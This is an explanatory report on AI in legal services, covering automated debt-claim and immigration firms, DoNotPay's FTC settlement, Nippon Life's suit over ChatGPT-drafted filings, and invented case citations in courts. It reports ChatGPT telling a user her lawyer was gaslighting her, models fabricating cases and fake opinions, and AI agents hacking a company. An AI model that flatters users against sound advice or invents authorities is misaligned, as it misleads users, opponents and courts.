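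A customer who replies can correct the mistake, but one who has moved house or is too frightened to open the envelope may get a default judgment without a judge considering whether the money was owed. An unpaid judgment usually stays on a public register for six years and makes it harder to borrow. A customer who hires a lawyer to fight a bad claim normally has to pay the legal fees even after winning, for the same reason that small creditors could not afford to sue.

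Cheap letters also make doubtful debts worth pursuing. In 2025 Young was planning to add automated texts and phone calls to debtors, with controls to prevent nuisance, and to expand into loans and debts between landlords and tenants. Doctors already use Garfield to collect from patients whose insurance did not cover the full cost of treatment, though they always start with the polite chaser. Tenants and patients are often less able to defend themselves than a hospitality business with its own barrister.

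Garfield is still too small to have had much effect on the courts. County court claims reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Litigation/Dispute Resolution*, but a firm with 600 claims in over a year cannot be the main cause.

The SRA expects firms to treat opponents properly. Its guidance describes a fictional claims firm that a tribunal fined £30,000 because its staff sent identical letters and ignored what the recipients had already told them. Debtors can complain to the SRA, but they cannot normally sue the other side's solicitor for negligence. It would therefore help if Garfield published how many of its default judgments were later cancelled by a court. This would reveal some of the mistakes that its clients have no reason to report.

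### LawFairy and immigration

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm that delivers its services through technology. LawFairy tells people whether they qualify for a British visa, settlement or citizenship. Its founder, Raj Panasar, learnt to code and in 2021 left his job as a corporate finance partner at a large law firm to build the system. An eligibility report costs £149 (Legal Futures, *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*). The service went live in April and covers more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy (2026).

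LawFairy uses generative AI for its interface, as the Law Gazette reported, but fixed rules produce every legal outcome. The same facts therefore always lead to the same answer, and anyone checking it can see which rules the program applied. Panasar said that people including immigration lawyers had tested LawFairy thousands of times, and that it does not need ongoing supervision. He did not say how many errors they found.

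LawFairy is a clearer case of unsupervised deployment than Garfield, even though Panasar prefers not to call it AI. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), defines AI as technology that can produce outputs nobody explicitly determined or programmed in advance. LawFairy's rules appear to fall outside that definition, but the firm has the same general duties of competence and supervision as any other.

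Fixed rules cannot hallucinate, but they can be wrong or out of date, and then everyone in the same situation gets the same wrong answer. Another fictional firm in the SRA's supervision guidance kept using a template for advice on leases after the standard terms had changed, and nobody noticed for more than five years. Panasar says he would adjust the system when immigration law changes, which is easier than retraining a language model but depends on him or a colleague spotting every relevant change.

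Mistakes can also do more harm in immigration. Garfield's users risk at most £10,000 and some fees. A LawFairy user who is wrongly told they qualify may pay for an application that fails, or stay in the country when they should have made other plans. Someone wrongly told they do not qualify may never apply, and nobody would find out about the mistake. The SRA's guidance lists deportation as a risk firms should consider when deciding how closely to supervise work, and says a supervisor of high-risk work might need some awareness of every file.

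LawFairy responds by automating only part of the field. Its head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, told Thomas that a large proportion of cases depend on objective criteria. The system flags the others, such as those that depend on an applicant's credibility or the right to family life, for a person to consider. It also advises vulnerable users to see a lawyer early.

Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that such a system may miss an exception or a discretion that its rules do not capture. Expert systems had this weakness in the 1980s. An applicant may not realise that a long absence to care for a dying parent matters, and the program cannot flag a fact that nobody gave it, whereas a good immigration lawyer would probably ask about the gap.

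Lund also doubts whether complaints procedures are ready for advice in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. LawFairy's records might make some complaints easier to resolve, though the applicant may have had to leave the country by then. An investigator could find the faulty rule more quickly than they could reconstruct a human adviser's reasoning from two years earlier.

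## Legal advice with no lawyer: DoNotPay and ChatGPT

Named solicitors are responsible for Garfield's letters. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", but according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, it had never had a lawyer test its legal features. The FTC accused the company of deceiving its customers in September 2024.

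### What DoNotPay sold

DoNotPay claimed to cover 200 areas of law, from speeding tickets to divorce settlements, and at one point charged $36 every two months. The FTC's *Complaint* describes advertisements saying that subscribers could sue anyone at the press of a button and get "ironclad" demand letters tailored to their case. The company warned people against using ordinary letter templates, saying that legal matters require proper knowledge. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers. A high-school student had written it for a site where the newspaper publishes young people's contributions.

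When a DoNotPay subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but gave everyone the same irrelevant reply. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault happened, because the deadline for suing usually runs from that date. DoNotPay also claimed that another feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not.

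DoNotPay's employees had not tested the accuracy of most of its legal features. The software connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot, but the company had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current collection of laws and court decisions. Subscribers complained that the service overlooked important legal issues and wrote documents they could not use. The service's error rate is unknown because the FTC did not give one and DoNotPay had done little to measure it.

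### The FTC's order

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court examined them. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 14 January 2025 and in force for 20 years, required the company to pay $193,000. At $36 every two months, that is about a year's fees from 890 subscribers. DoNotPay also had to email notice of the settlement to everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

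DoNotPay may continue to sell legal help, but it cannot say that its service works like a human lawyer without evidence from tests or studies. Qualified people must have carried these out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The same rule applies if DoNotPay ever offers medical or accounting services. CrossBeam's unexplained 95% accuracy figure would probably not meet this standard.

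The advertisements date from 2023. A service built on a current model would ask better questions and write a better letter, but it could still get a deadline wrong. Its maker would still need to test how often that happens before comparing it with a lawyer.

### Why unauthorised practice is hard to apply to software

The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021 for the unauthorised practice of law, meaning doing a lawyer's work for other people without a licence. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. The Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, and the company replied that it had removed the phrase and every product that generated legal documents. The FTC found that the company was still using "robot lawyer" that November. The FTC never had to decide whether DoNotPay was practising law, because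 its case was about advertising.

American states did not always require a licence to practise law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the example of an 1842 New Hampshire law that let any citizen over 21 practise. Illinois was stricter. In 1841, its Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, to protect litigants from the mistakes of "pretenders". Companies began to compete with lawyers for legal work in the late nineteenth century, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. People can still represent themselves in court without a licence.

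Illinois courts define the practice of law to include preparing court papers and, in general, giving clients any legal advice. Publishing general legal information is lawful, so anyone may sell a book on how to write a will, but a neighbour who writes one for you may be breaking the law. Older legal software fell between the two, because it asked users questions and chose standard clauses to match their answers. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned one such program, Quicken Family Lawyer. The state legislature quickly exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

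A chatbot that reads a user's letters and drafts a motion about them is much more like the neighbour than the book. But no individual at the company writes the motion or sees it before the user does. The remedy is also awkward, because a court can order a neighbour to stop without affecting anyone else, but an order against a chatbot could end its legal help for everyone in the state.

### Dela Torre's filings

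Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer but did not want the advice she was given. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which insured her against long-term disability through her employer, stopped paying her benefits in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims over the policy in return for a payment. The court then dismissed her case permanently.

Nippon Life (2026) describes what happened next in the complaint it filed against OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March. In January 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that this was impossible. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case in a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. The judge refused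 in February 2025, because "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

Nippon Life counts 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the closed case. In a second lawsuit, it counts 44 more motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without the usual proof. In one motion, Dela Torre demanded medical proof that Nippon Life's lawyer had been injured, after the court had given the lawyer extra time. Another filing cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* calls the citation garbled, which seems fair, since the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about arbitration.

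Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helping her abuse the court process. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

Nippon Life's claim about the settlement is weakened by its own account, in which Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January that she wanted to reopen the case, four days before she began asking ChatGPT for legal help. The chatbot may have strengthened her resolve, but it did not give her the idea. Nippon Life is more convincing when it argues that someone with no legal training, who says she has damaged hands and elbows, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT.

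An accurate citation would not have improved the motions. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was in ChatGPT's design, because OpenAI had not built it to refuse to practise law. A refusal would have prevented the motions, but so would telling her that her lawyer was right and she could not reopen the case. ChatGPT apparently commented instead on how his letter treated her feelings.

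### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with whatever tools she liked, and that the judge in her cases could deal with any bad arguments.

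The point about self-representation is strong. If Dela Torre had copied her motions from a book of legal forms, few people would blame the publisher. The point about knowledge is harder to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's case. As Kalish observes, the company praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice, then says it predicts words and cannot know or intend anything.

Nippon Life replied that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That may show that a model can pursue a goal, but not that ChatGPT wanted Dela Torre to break a contract.

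According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to forbid the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon Life treats the absence of an earlier ban as a sign of complicity. The ban does not by itself change how ChatGPT answers users, so it would do little to protect another user in Dela Torre's position.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court had not decided whether ChatGPT practised law. Nippon Life sued under Illinois's older statute, written for unlicensed individuals, although Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious fit. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT is not a person, the court may not decide whether a company can lawfully give legal advice through a chatbot.

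### Who pays for a missed deadline?

Unlike Nippon Life, which was Dela Torre's opponent, a user who loses money by following bad advice would have to rely on other kinds of claim. Suppose a woman in Illinois breaks her wrist on a shop's wet floor. She has two years to sue for personal injury, but an AI service tells her she has five, the state's limit for property damage. She files after 26 months, and the court dismisses a claim that was worth $40,000.

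If a lawyer had given her this advice, she could sue for professional negligence. She would have to show that the lawyer owed her a duty of care, did worse than a reasonably competent lawyer would have done, and caused her loss as a result. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, and getting a common deadline wrong is a standard example of breaching it. The loss is harder to prove because she must show that she would have won her case against the shop. An Illinois court would normally award the full $40,000 if she probably would have won. An English court would usually value the lost chance, so with a 60% chance of success she would get $24,000. The lawyer's insurer would probably pay the damages.

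An AI company does not take on clients in this way. Its lawyers would say that it never offered a professional's skill, and would point to terms telling users not to rely on the output. A finding of unauthorised practice might help her. In 1983 the Washington State Supreme Court held a company that had done legal work on a property sale to a lawyer's standard of care. If Illinois courts treated AI companies the same way, a company could not avoid a lawyer's duties by having no lawyer do the work.

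Under consumer protection law, her case would depend on what the company had told her. Individuals cannot sue under the federal law that the FTC used, but an Illinois statute lets consumers recover losses caused by deception. She would have a reasonable case against a service advertised like DoNotPay. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay claimed to use legal expertise to avoid problems with time limits. Her case would be much weaker against a general chatbot whose maker had promised nothing about deadlines and had warned her to check. A refund would barely help, since a year of DoNotPay cost about $216.

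A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, and she would not need to prove that the company owed her a lawyer's duty. She could argue that the service should have calculated deadlines with fixed code, as Garfield does, or prompted her to specify what kind of claim she had. The Daily Journal suggests that a court might also consider whether the warnings were adequate and whether the marketing encouraged people to rely on the legal analysis.

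The main obstacle is that the software caused her only a financial loss. American product liability mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that buyers generally cannot use it to recover purely financial losses. Her broken wrist does not change this, because the floor caused that injury.

She would face the same problem in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological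 harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not purely financial loss, so she would need to find another claim under national law.

The directive could do much more for patients. If an AI system recommended ten times the right dose and the patient's kidneys failed, the directive would cover that kind of injury. The patient might still have to argue that the dose was a defect in the software and not just incorrect information. The EU's top court ruled in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that works out a dose for one patient is different from a newspaper column, but the courts have not yet decided where incorrect information ends and a software defect begins.

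### Compared with no help at all

The woman with the broken wrist could probably have found a lawyer willing to work for a share of her compensation, but a tenant facing eviction usually cannot, because there is no payout to share. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Pierga (2026) reports in *GPT, Esquire* that people without lawyers filed half of all new federal appeals in 2025.

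For these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a court form and a search engine. A chatbot that gets one deadline in twenty wrong may still do better than a tenant who is guessing. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of the papers filed by people representing themselves, so many of them already seem to find AI useful. Some advocates of wider access to legal help worry about the effect of Nippon Life's lawsuit, according to Law360.

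This is a good argument for allowing AI to give general legal help, but it is a poor defence of what happened in these two cases. DoNotPay's customers could have used a free template, but the company discouraged them from doing so. Dela Torre already had correct advice from a lawyer. Bad legal help also burdens other people. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000, and judges had to read every motion. The argument would be stronger with evidence on outcomes. A court could collect it by offering a chatbot to a random half of the unrepresented tenants on its list, then comparing how many in each half met their deadlines and kept their homes.

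### Bills to restrict or permit legal chatbots

A New York bill, S7263, would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that a person would need a licence to give in law, medicine and several other professions, and would let injured users sue for their actual losses. If the woman with the broken wrist lived in New York and missed a deadline there, she could seek her $40,000 without first proving that the company owed her a lawyer's duty or had advertised falsely. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a disclaimer would not protect the company. Texas adopted the opposite rule for legal software in 1999, under which a disclaimer does protect the seller.

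She would sue whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, notes that the bill exempts developers who only license the underlying technology. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but a company like DoNotPay would be liable for a service it had built on OpenAI's model. So would a small charity that built a chatbot for tenants, though it could less easily afford a lawsuit.

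A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supports the bill. Its members know the risks of bad legal advice, but lawyers also benefit when the law limits their competitors. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill goes far beyond chatbots that impersonate lawyers and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A cautious company might therefore block most legal questions, even simple ones about where to file a form. In 2025, California took a narrower approach in healthcare by banning AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional.

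S7263 reached its third reading in the New York Senate on 4 March 2026, according to Dechert, but still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's approval. Its sponsors have since amended it.

Utah's Supreme Court, by contrast, has run a regulatory sandbox for legal services since 2020. It is open to companies, including software providers, which must report data on their services and on consumer complaints. These reports would not reveal every missed deadline, because some users never learn that they had a claim, but they would give the regulator more information than DoNotPay ever collected.

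## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers normally support a point of law by citing earlier court decisions. When an AI system writes the argument, some of those decisions may not exist. Dela Torre, who cited a nonexistent case in one of her motions, had no legal training. Lawyers have made the same mistake, although they know how to look up a case and can lose their licences for misleading a court. They are responsible for the filings they sign, so they should have reviewed each of these before submitting it.

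### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their answer to the airline's request to dismiss the claim, because their subscription to a legal database covered few federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

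In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others raised the problem. The case became a landmark, though Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists an earlier one in which a Brazilian court fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a submission co-written with ChatGPT.

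Castel attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the text of *Varghese*, including links to other fake cases. They removed it within days. Both now put a warning on any decision that discusses fake citations and try to leave those citations unlinked. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had mentioned *Varghese*, while disciplining another lawyer.

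### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He built it after telling students about hallucinations and finding that he had no figures on them. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

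The database grew quickly in 2025 and has grown more steadily since. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) that he was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six by December, when the total was 712. The total reached 1,455 in mid-May, and the average was about five new cases a day both from December to May and from May to October. The number of these filings that courts find each month may have stopped rising, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of what he can record. He said in December that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

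British courts have the same problem on a smaller scale. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) admits he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Days later, a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* said a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so a lawyer can pick up a fake case without deciding to use AI.

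### Why a model invents a case

American case citations have a fixed form. *Mata*, cited as 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement's third series. Language models learn this form from many examples, so they can produce names, a volume, a page, a court and a year that look right together. But a model working from memory predicts text without looking anything up. If a case appeared only a few times in its training data, the model may assign similar probabilities to many page numbers, and it will write one of them with no more hedging than it would use for a famous case.

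Asking a model for a decision that supports a particular argument can make a fake more likely. If no such decision exists, the model should say so, but legal writing usually backs a statement of law with a case, so a supporting case is the more typical continuation. Training can also encourage guessing. If a developer's tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

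Developers can reduce the number of invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the software searches a collection of real documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then copy the names and numbers of real cases.

The search may still miss the most important decision, or return one that a higher court has since overruled. Even if it finds the right case, the model may describe it wrongly. For example, the woman with the broken wrist has two years to sue in Illinois, but the search might find a real decision in which an injured man argued that he had five years and the court disagreed. Judges usually set out each side's argument before ruling on it, so the decision would contain a clear statement that the limit is five years. A model could quote that statement accurately and present it as the court's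 ruling.

Lexis now plans to tell its users which kind of hallucination a decision discusses. It distinguishes four kinds, and they differ in how hard they are to detect:

| What is false | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|
| The whole citation | Look it up and find nothing |
| The case name, attached to another case's citation | Look it up and find a case with a different name |
| A quotation from a real case | Search the text of the decision |
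| What a real case decided | Read the decision and understand it |

Even for *Mata*, Charlotin's entry lists seven misrepresentations of case law in addition to the invented cases. Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in incidents up to December 2025. But they are the easiest type for an opponent to prove, so misdescribed cases may be more common than the ranking suggests.

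ChatGPT made up police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to catch this, because searching a database of decisions would not expose invented facts.

### Who filed them

Most of the American filings came from people without lawyers. In October 2026 Vaquill counted 885 entries (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. The rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. The proportions were almost the same a year earlier. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries concerned people or companies without lawyers, 18% concerned lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

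For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked up the lawyers who were caught, and their firms, in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

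These figures do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Most American law firms are small, so small firms would dominate almost any list of firms. Large firms also do a lot of work, such as company sales, that never reaches a court. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. The sample also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

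### Why the count is not an error rate

The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI. 587 entries would be about one in 170 if American lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents, and about one in 1,700 if they had filed a million.

The number of errors is uncertain too. A false citation reaches the database only if someone notices it, the court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database misses fake cases that a judge ignores without comment or that an opponent doesn't check before settling. Even the errors that courts discuss are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American decisions, but Lexis had attached its warning to 889 and Westlaw to 797.

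The rise in entries therefore doesn't mean that AI tools have become less accurate. More people use them, and opposing lawyers now have a reason to look for mistakes because courts have begun to make the side that filed them pay for the time spent finding them. Errors also appear after a delay. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a November 2026 Delaware ruling about a brief from the previous year, so some of the newest entries involve old tools.

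### How accurate are legal research tools?

To estimate a tool's accuracy, researchers have to give it a fixed set of questions and mark every answer. In early research described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, general chatbots gave false answers to between 58% and 82% of legal queries. Legal database companies then promised that their own AI tools would avoid the problem by searching real cases first.

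In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested those promises on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model from the same period, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. People still quote these results, but the team first released them in May 2024, so they describe products that are now more than two years old.

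In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared newer AI tools with lawyers on general research questions. The AI tools matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2025). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Thomson Reuters has since published an evaluation of its own product, which is less convincing than an independent test.

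Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which the company updated in August 2026, sets a stricter test. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points each answer must contain, about nine on average. AI agents answered the questions by searching case law and the web, and another AI model marked the answers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored about 91% of the available marks, but only 55% of its answers contained every required point. An answer that misses one point in ten can still look complete, and the missing point may be the exception that decides the client's case. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

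OpenAI's Astra for Law is the general model GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American cases, statutes and regulations. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that Astra for Law correctly answered 54% of 200 questions from Vals AI's benchmark, compared with 38.7% for the same model with only web search. The index and instructions together gave a large improvement, but 92 of the 200 answers still failed.

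OpenAI released an updated version of Astra for Law in November. It came first in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which gives AI agents 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that is for sale. The updated version made about one serious false statement for every 33 tasks. It met 94% of the individual requirements, but met every requirement in only 21% of the tasks.

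Other models produced far more false statements. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96% of the requirements, the highest share among the top 15 entries, but it averaged 1.7 serious false statements per task, making it one of the least reliable models on the list. A lawyer who judged its reports by how thorough they seemed would have trusted it.

The older figure of 17% to 33% is therefore a poor guide to the best current tools, but no 2026 figure replaces it directly. Artificial Analysis checks each report against the documents supplied with the task, so it measures how often a model misstates contracts, not court decisions. Vals AI measures whether answers are complete and correct, and many of the failures it records involve no invention. These results suggest that a lawyer with a good tool is now more likely to miss an important point than to cite an invented case. Lawyers who rely on a free chatbot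 or the AI answer above their search results may still get many invented cases.

### Why didn't the lawyers check?

Lawyers knew much less about hallucinations in 2023, and some could plausibly say they did not know a chatbot might make up a case. After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would keep others from making the same mistake, a hope he later called naive (Willison, 2025). The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then to 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

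Ignorance cannot explain all of the later cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and where over 200 staff had received training. He still filed a brief with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. When he learned of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

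Time pressure is a more plausible cause. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives and unreliable colleagues, all of which are harder to manage in a small practice. But lawyers were short of time long before 2023, and they rarely cited invented cases. A rushed lawyer used to find too few cases or misread them. With a chatbot, the same lawyer can get an argument that looks complete in a minute.

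Time pressure also doesn't explain what some lawyers did after they were caught, when checking was their most urgent task. Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases. In a lawsuit involving the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, lawyers replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected version that cited more of them, according to *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026). These lawyers either still trusted the tool or worried more about admitting the mistake than about repeating it.

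A lawyer may know that AI models invent cases and still trust a particular paragraph, especially if it comes from a familiar legal publisher. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted providers. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill found that about 30 to 40 name one made for lawyers.

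Better tools may make this kind of automation bias worse. A lawyer who checks citations will soon stop trusting a tool that invents one in ten. But if the tool invents one in a thousand, the lawyer may check several hundred without finding a problem and then decide that checking is a waste of time.

Anyone can use CourtListener, a free public database of American decisions, to confirm in a few minutes that ten cases exist. Time and expense are therefore poor excuses for citing a fake one. Reading all ten closely enough to be sure what they decided might take two and a half hours. At $300 an hour, that is $750 of a lawyer's time, which could use up most of what the AI saved. If a court had a one in 100 chance of finding a mistake and the fine were $3,000, the expected fine would be only $30. That probability is made up, and a lawyer also risks losing a client and a reputation, but the example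 suggests why someone might confirm that the cases exist without reading them.

Responsibility also becomes unclear when several lawyers work on one document, and each may assume that someone else has read the cases. In the Delaware case, the local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and fined the other two $3,000.

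These explanations apply to a small minority of lawyers. The United States has more than a million, and most of them now use AI. The database covers only fake citations that courts have discussed, so it can't be used to count the lawyers who found a fake case in a draft and deleted it.

### Do sanctions work?

Penalties have become heavier in the worst cases. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By October 2026 the largest amount for an American lawyer in Charlotin's database was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. Some judges have also imposed nonmonetary penalties. One barred a California lawyer from representing clients any further in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our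 Collective Character'*. Another imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can punish a client who did nothing wrong. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

Most lawyers in the database faced much smaller penalties. Only 158 of the 587 entries record a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. It is hard to tell whether these penalties deter other lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers kept rising as fines grew, but so did the use of AI, and the number might have risen faster without the fines. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

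Courts give lawyers a reason to be honest once someone finds a mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said disclosing the AI use and apologising might have reduced the penalty. The prospect of a lighter penalty should lead lawyers to correct errors faster, which saves judges and opponents time, but it doesn't address errors that nobody notices.

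### Certificates and training

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use in all its cases but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned in *Lnu*.

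A certificate reminds a busy lawyer to check at the moment of filing and makes it harder to claim ignorance later. But it adds little to a lawyer's existing duties, because a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies under the federal courts' Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Someone who signs a filing without reading the cases can sign a certificate just as easily. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might need to require a declaration about AI's fallibility, with compulsory training from every state bar, but expects some lawyers to sign it and file fake cases anyway. Florida's rule is better than a general declaration because it specifies what a lawyer must check, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

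### Automatic citation checks

Software can do the simplest check without relying on anyone's diligence. It extracts each citation, looks it up in a database of decisions and compares the names. Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan and publishes its reports on some of the filings in his database of filings. Such a checker should catch most cases that are entirely invented, because it searches a list of real decisions rather than relying on a language model's memory. No independent test has measured how many errors these checkers miss. They may also wrongly flag real decisions that are missing from the list.

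Checking a quotation is only slightly harder, as long as the software has the full text of the decision. Checking what a case decided is much harder. A language model can compare a lawyer's description with the decision and flag a likely mismatch, but current tools still make mistakes on similar work. A lawyer might also take a report with no warnings as proof that the argument is sound. The five-year quotation in the Illinois example would pass both simpler checks. Garfield avoids the problem by never proposing case law, but a lawyer with an unusual case needs precedent.

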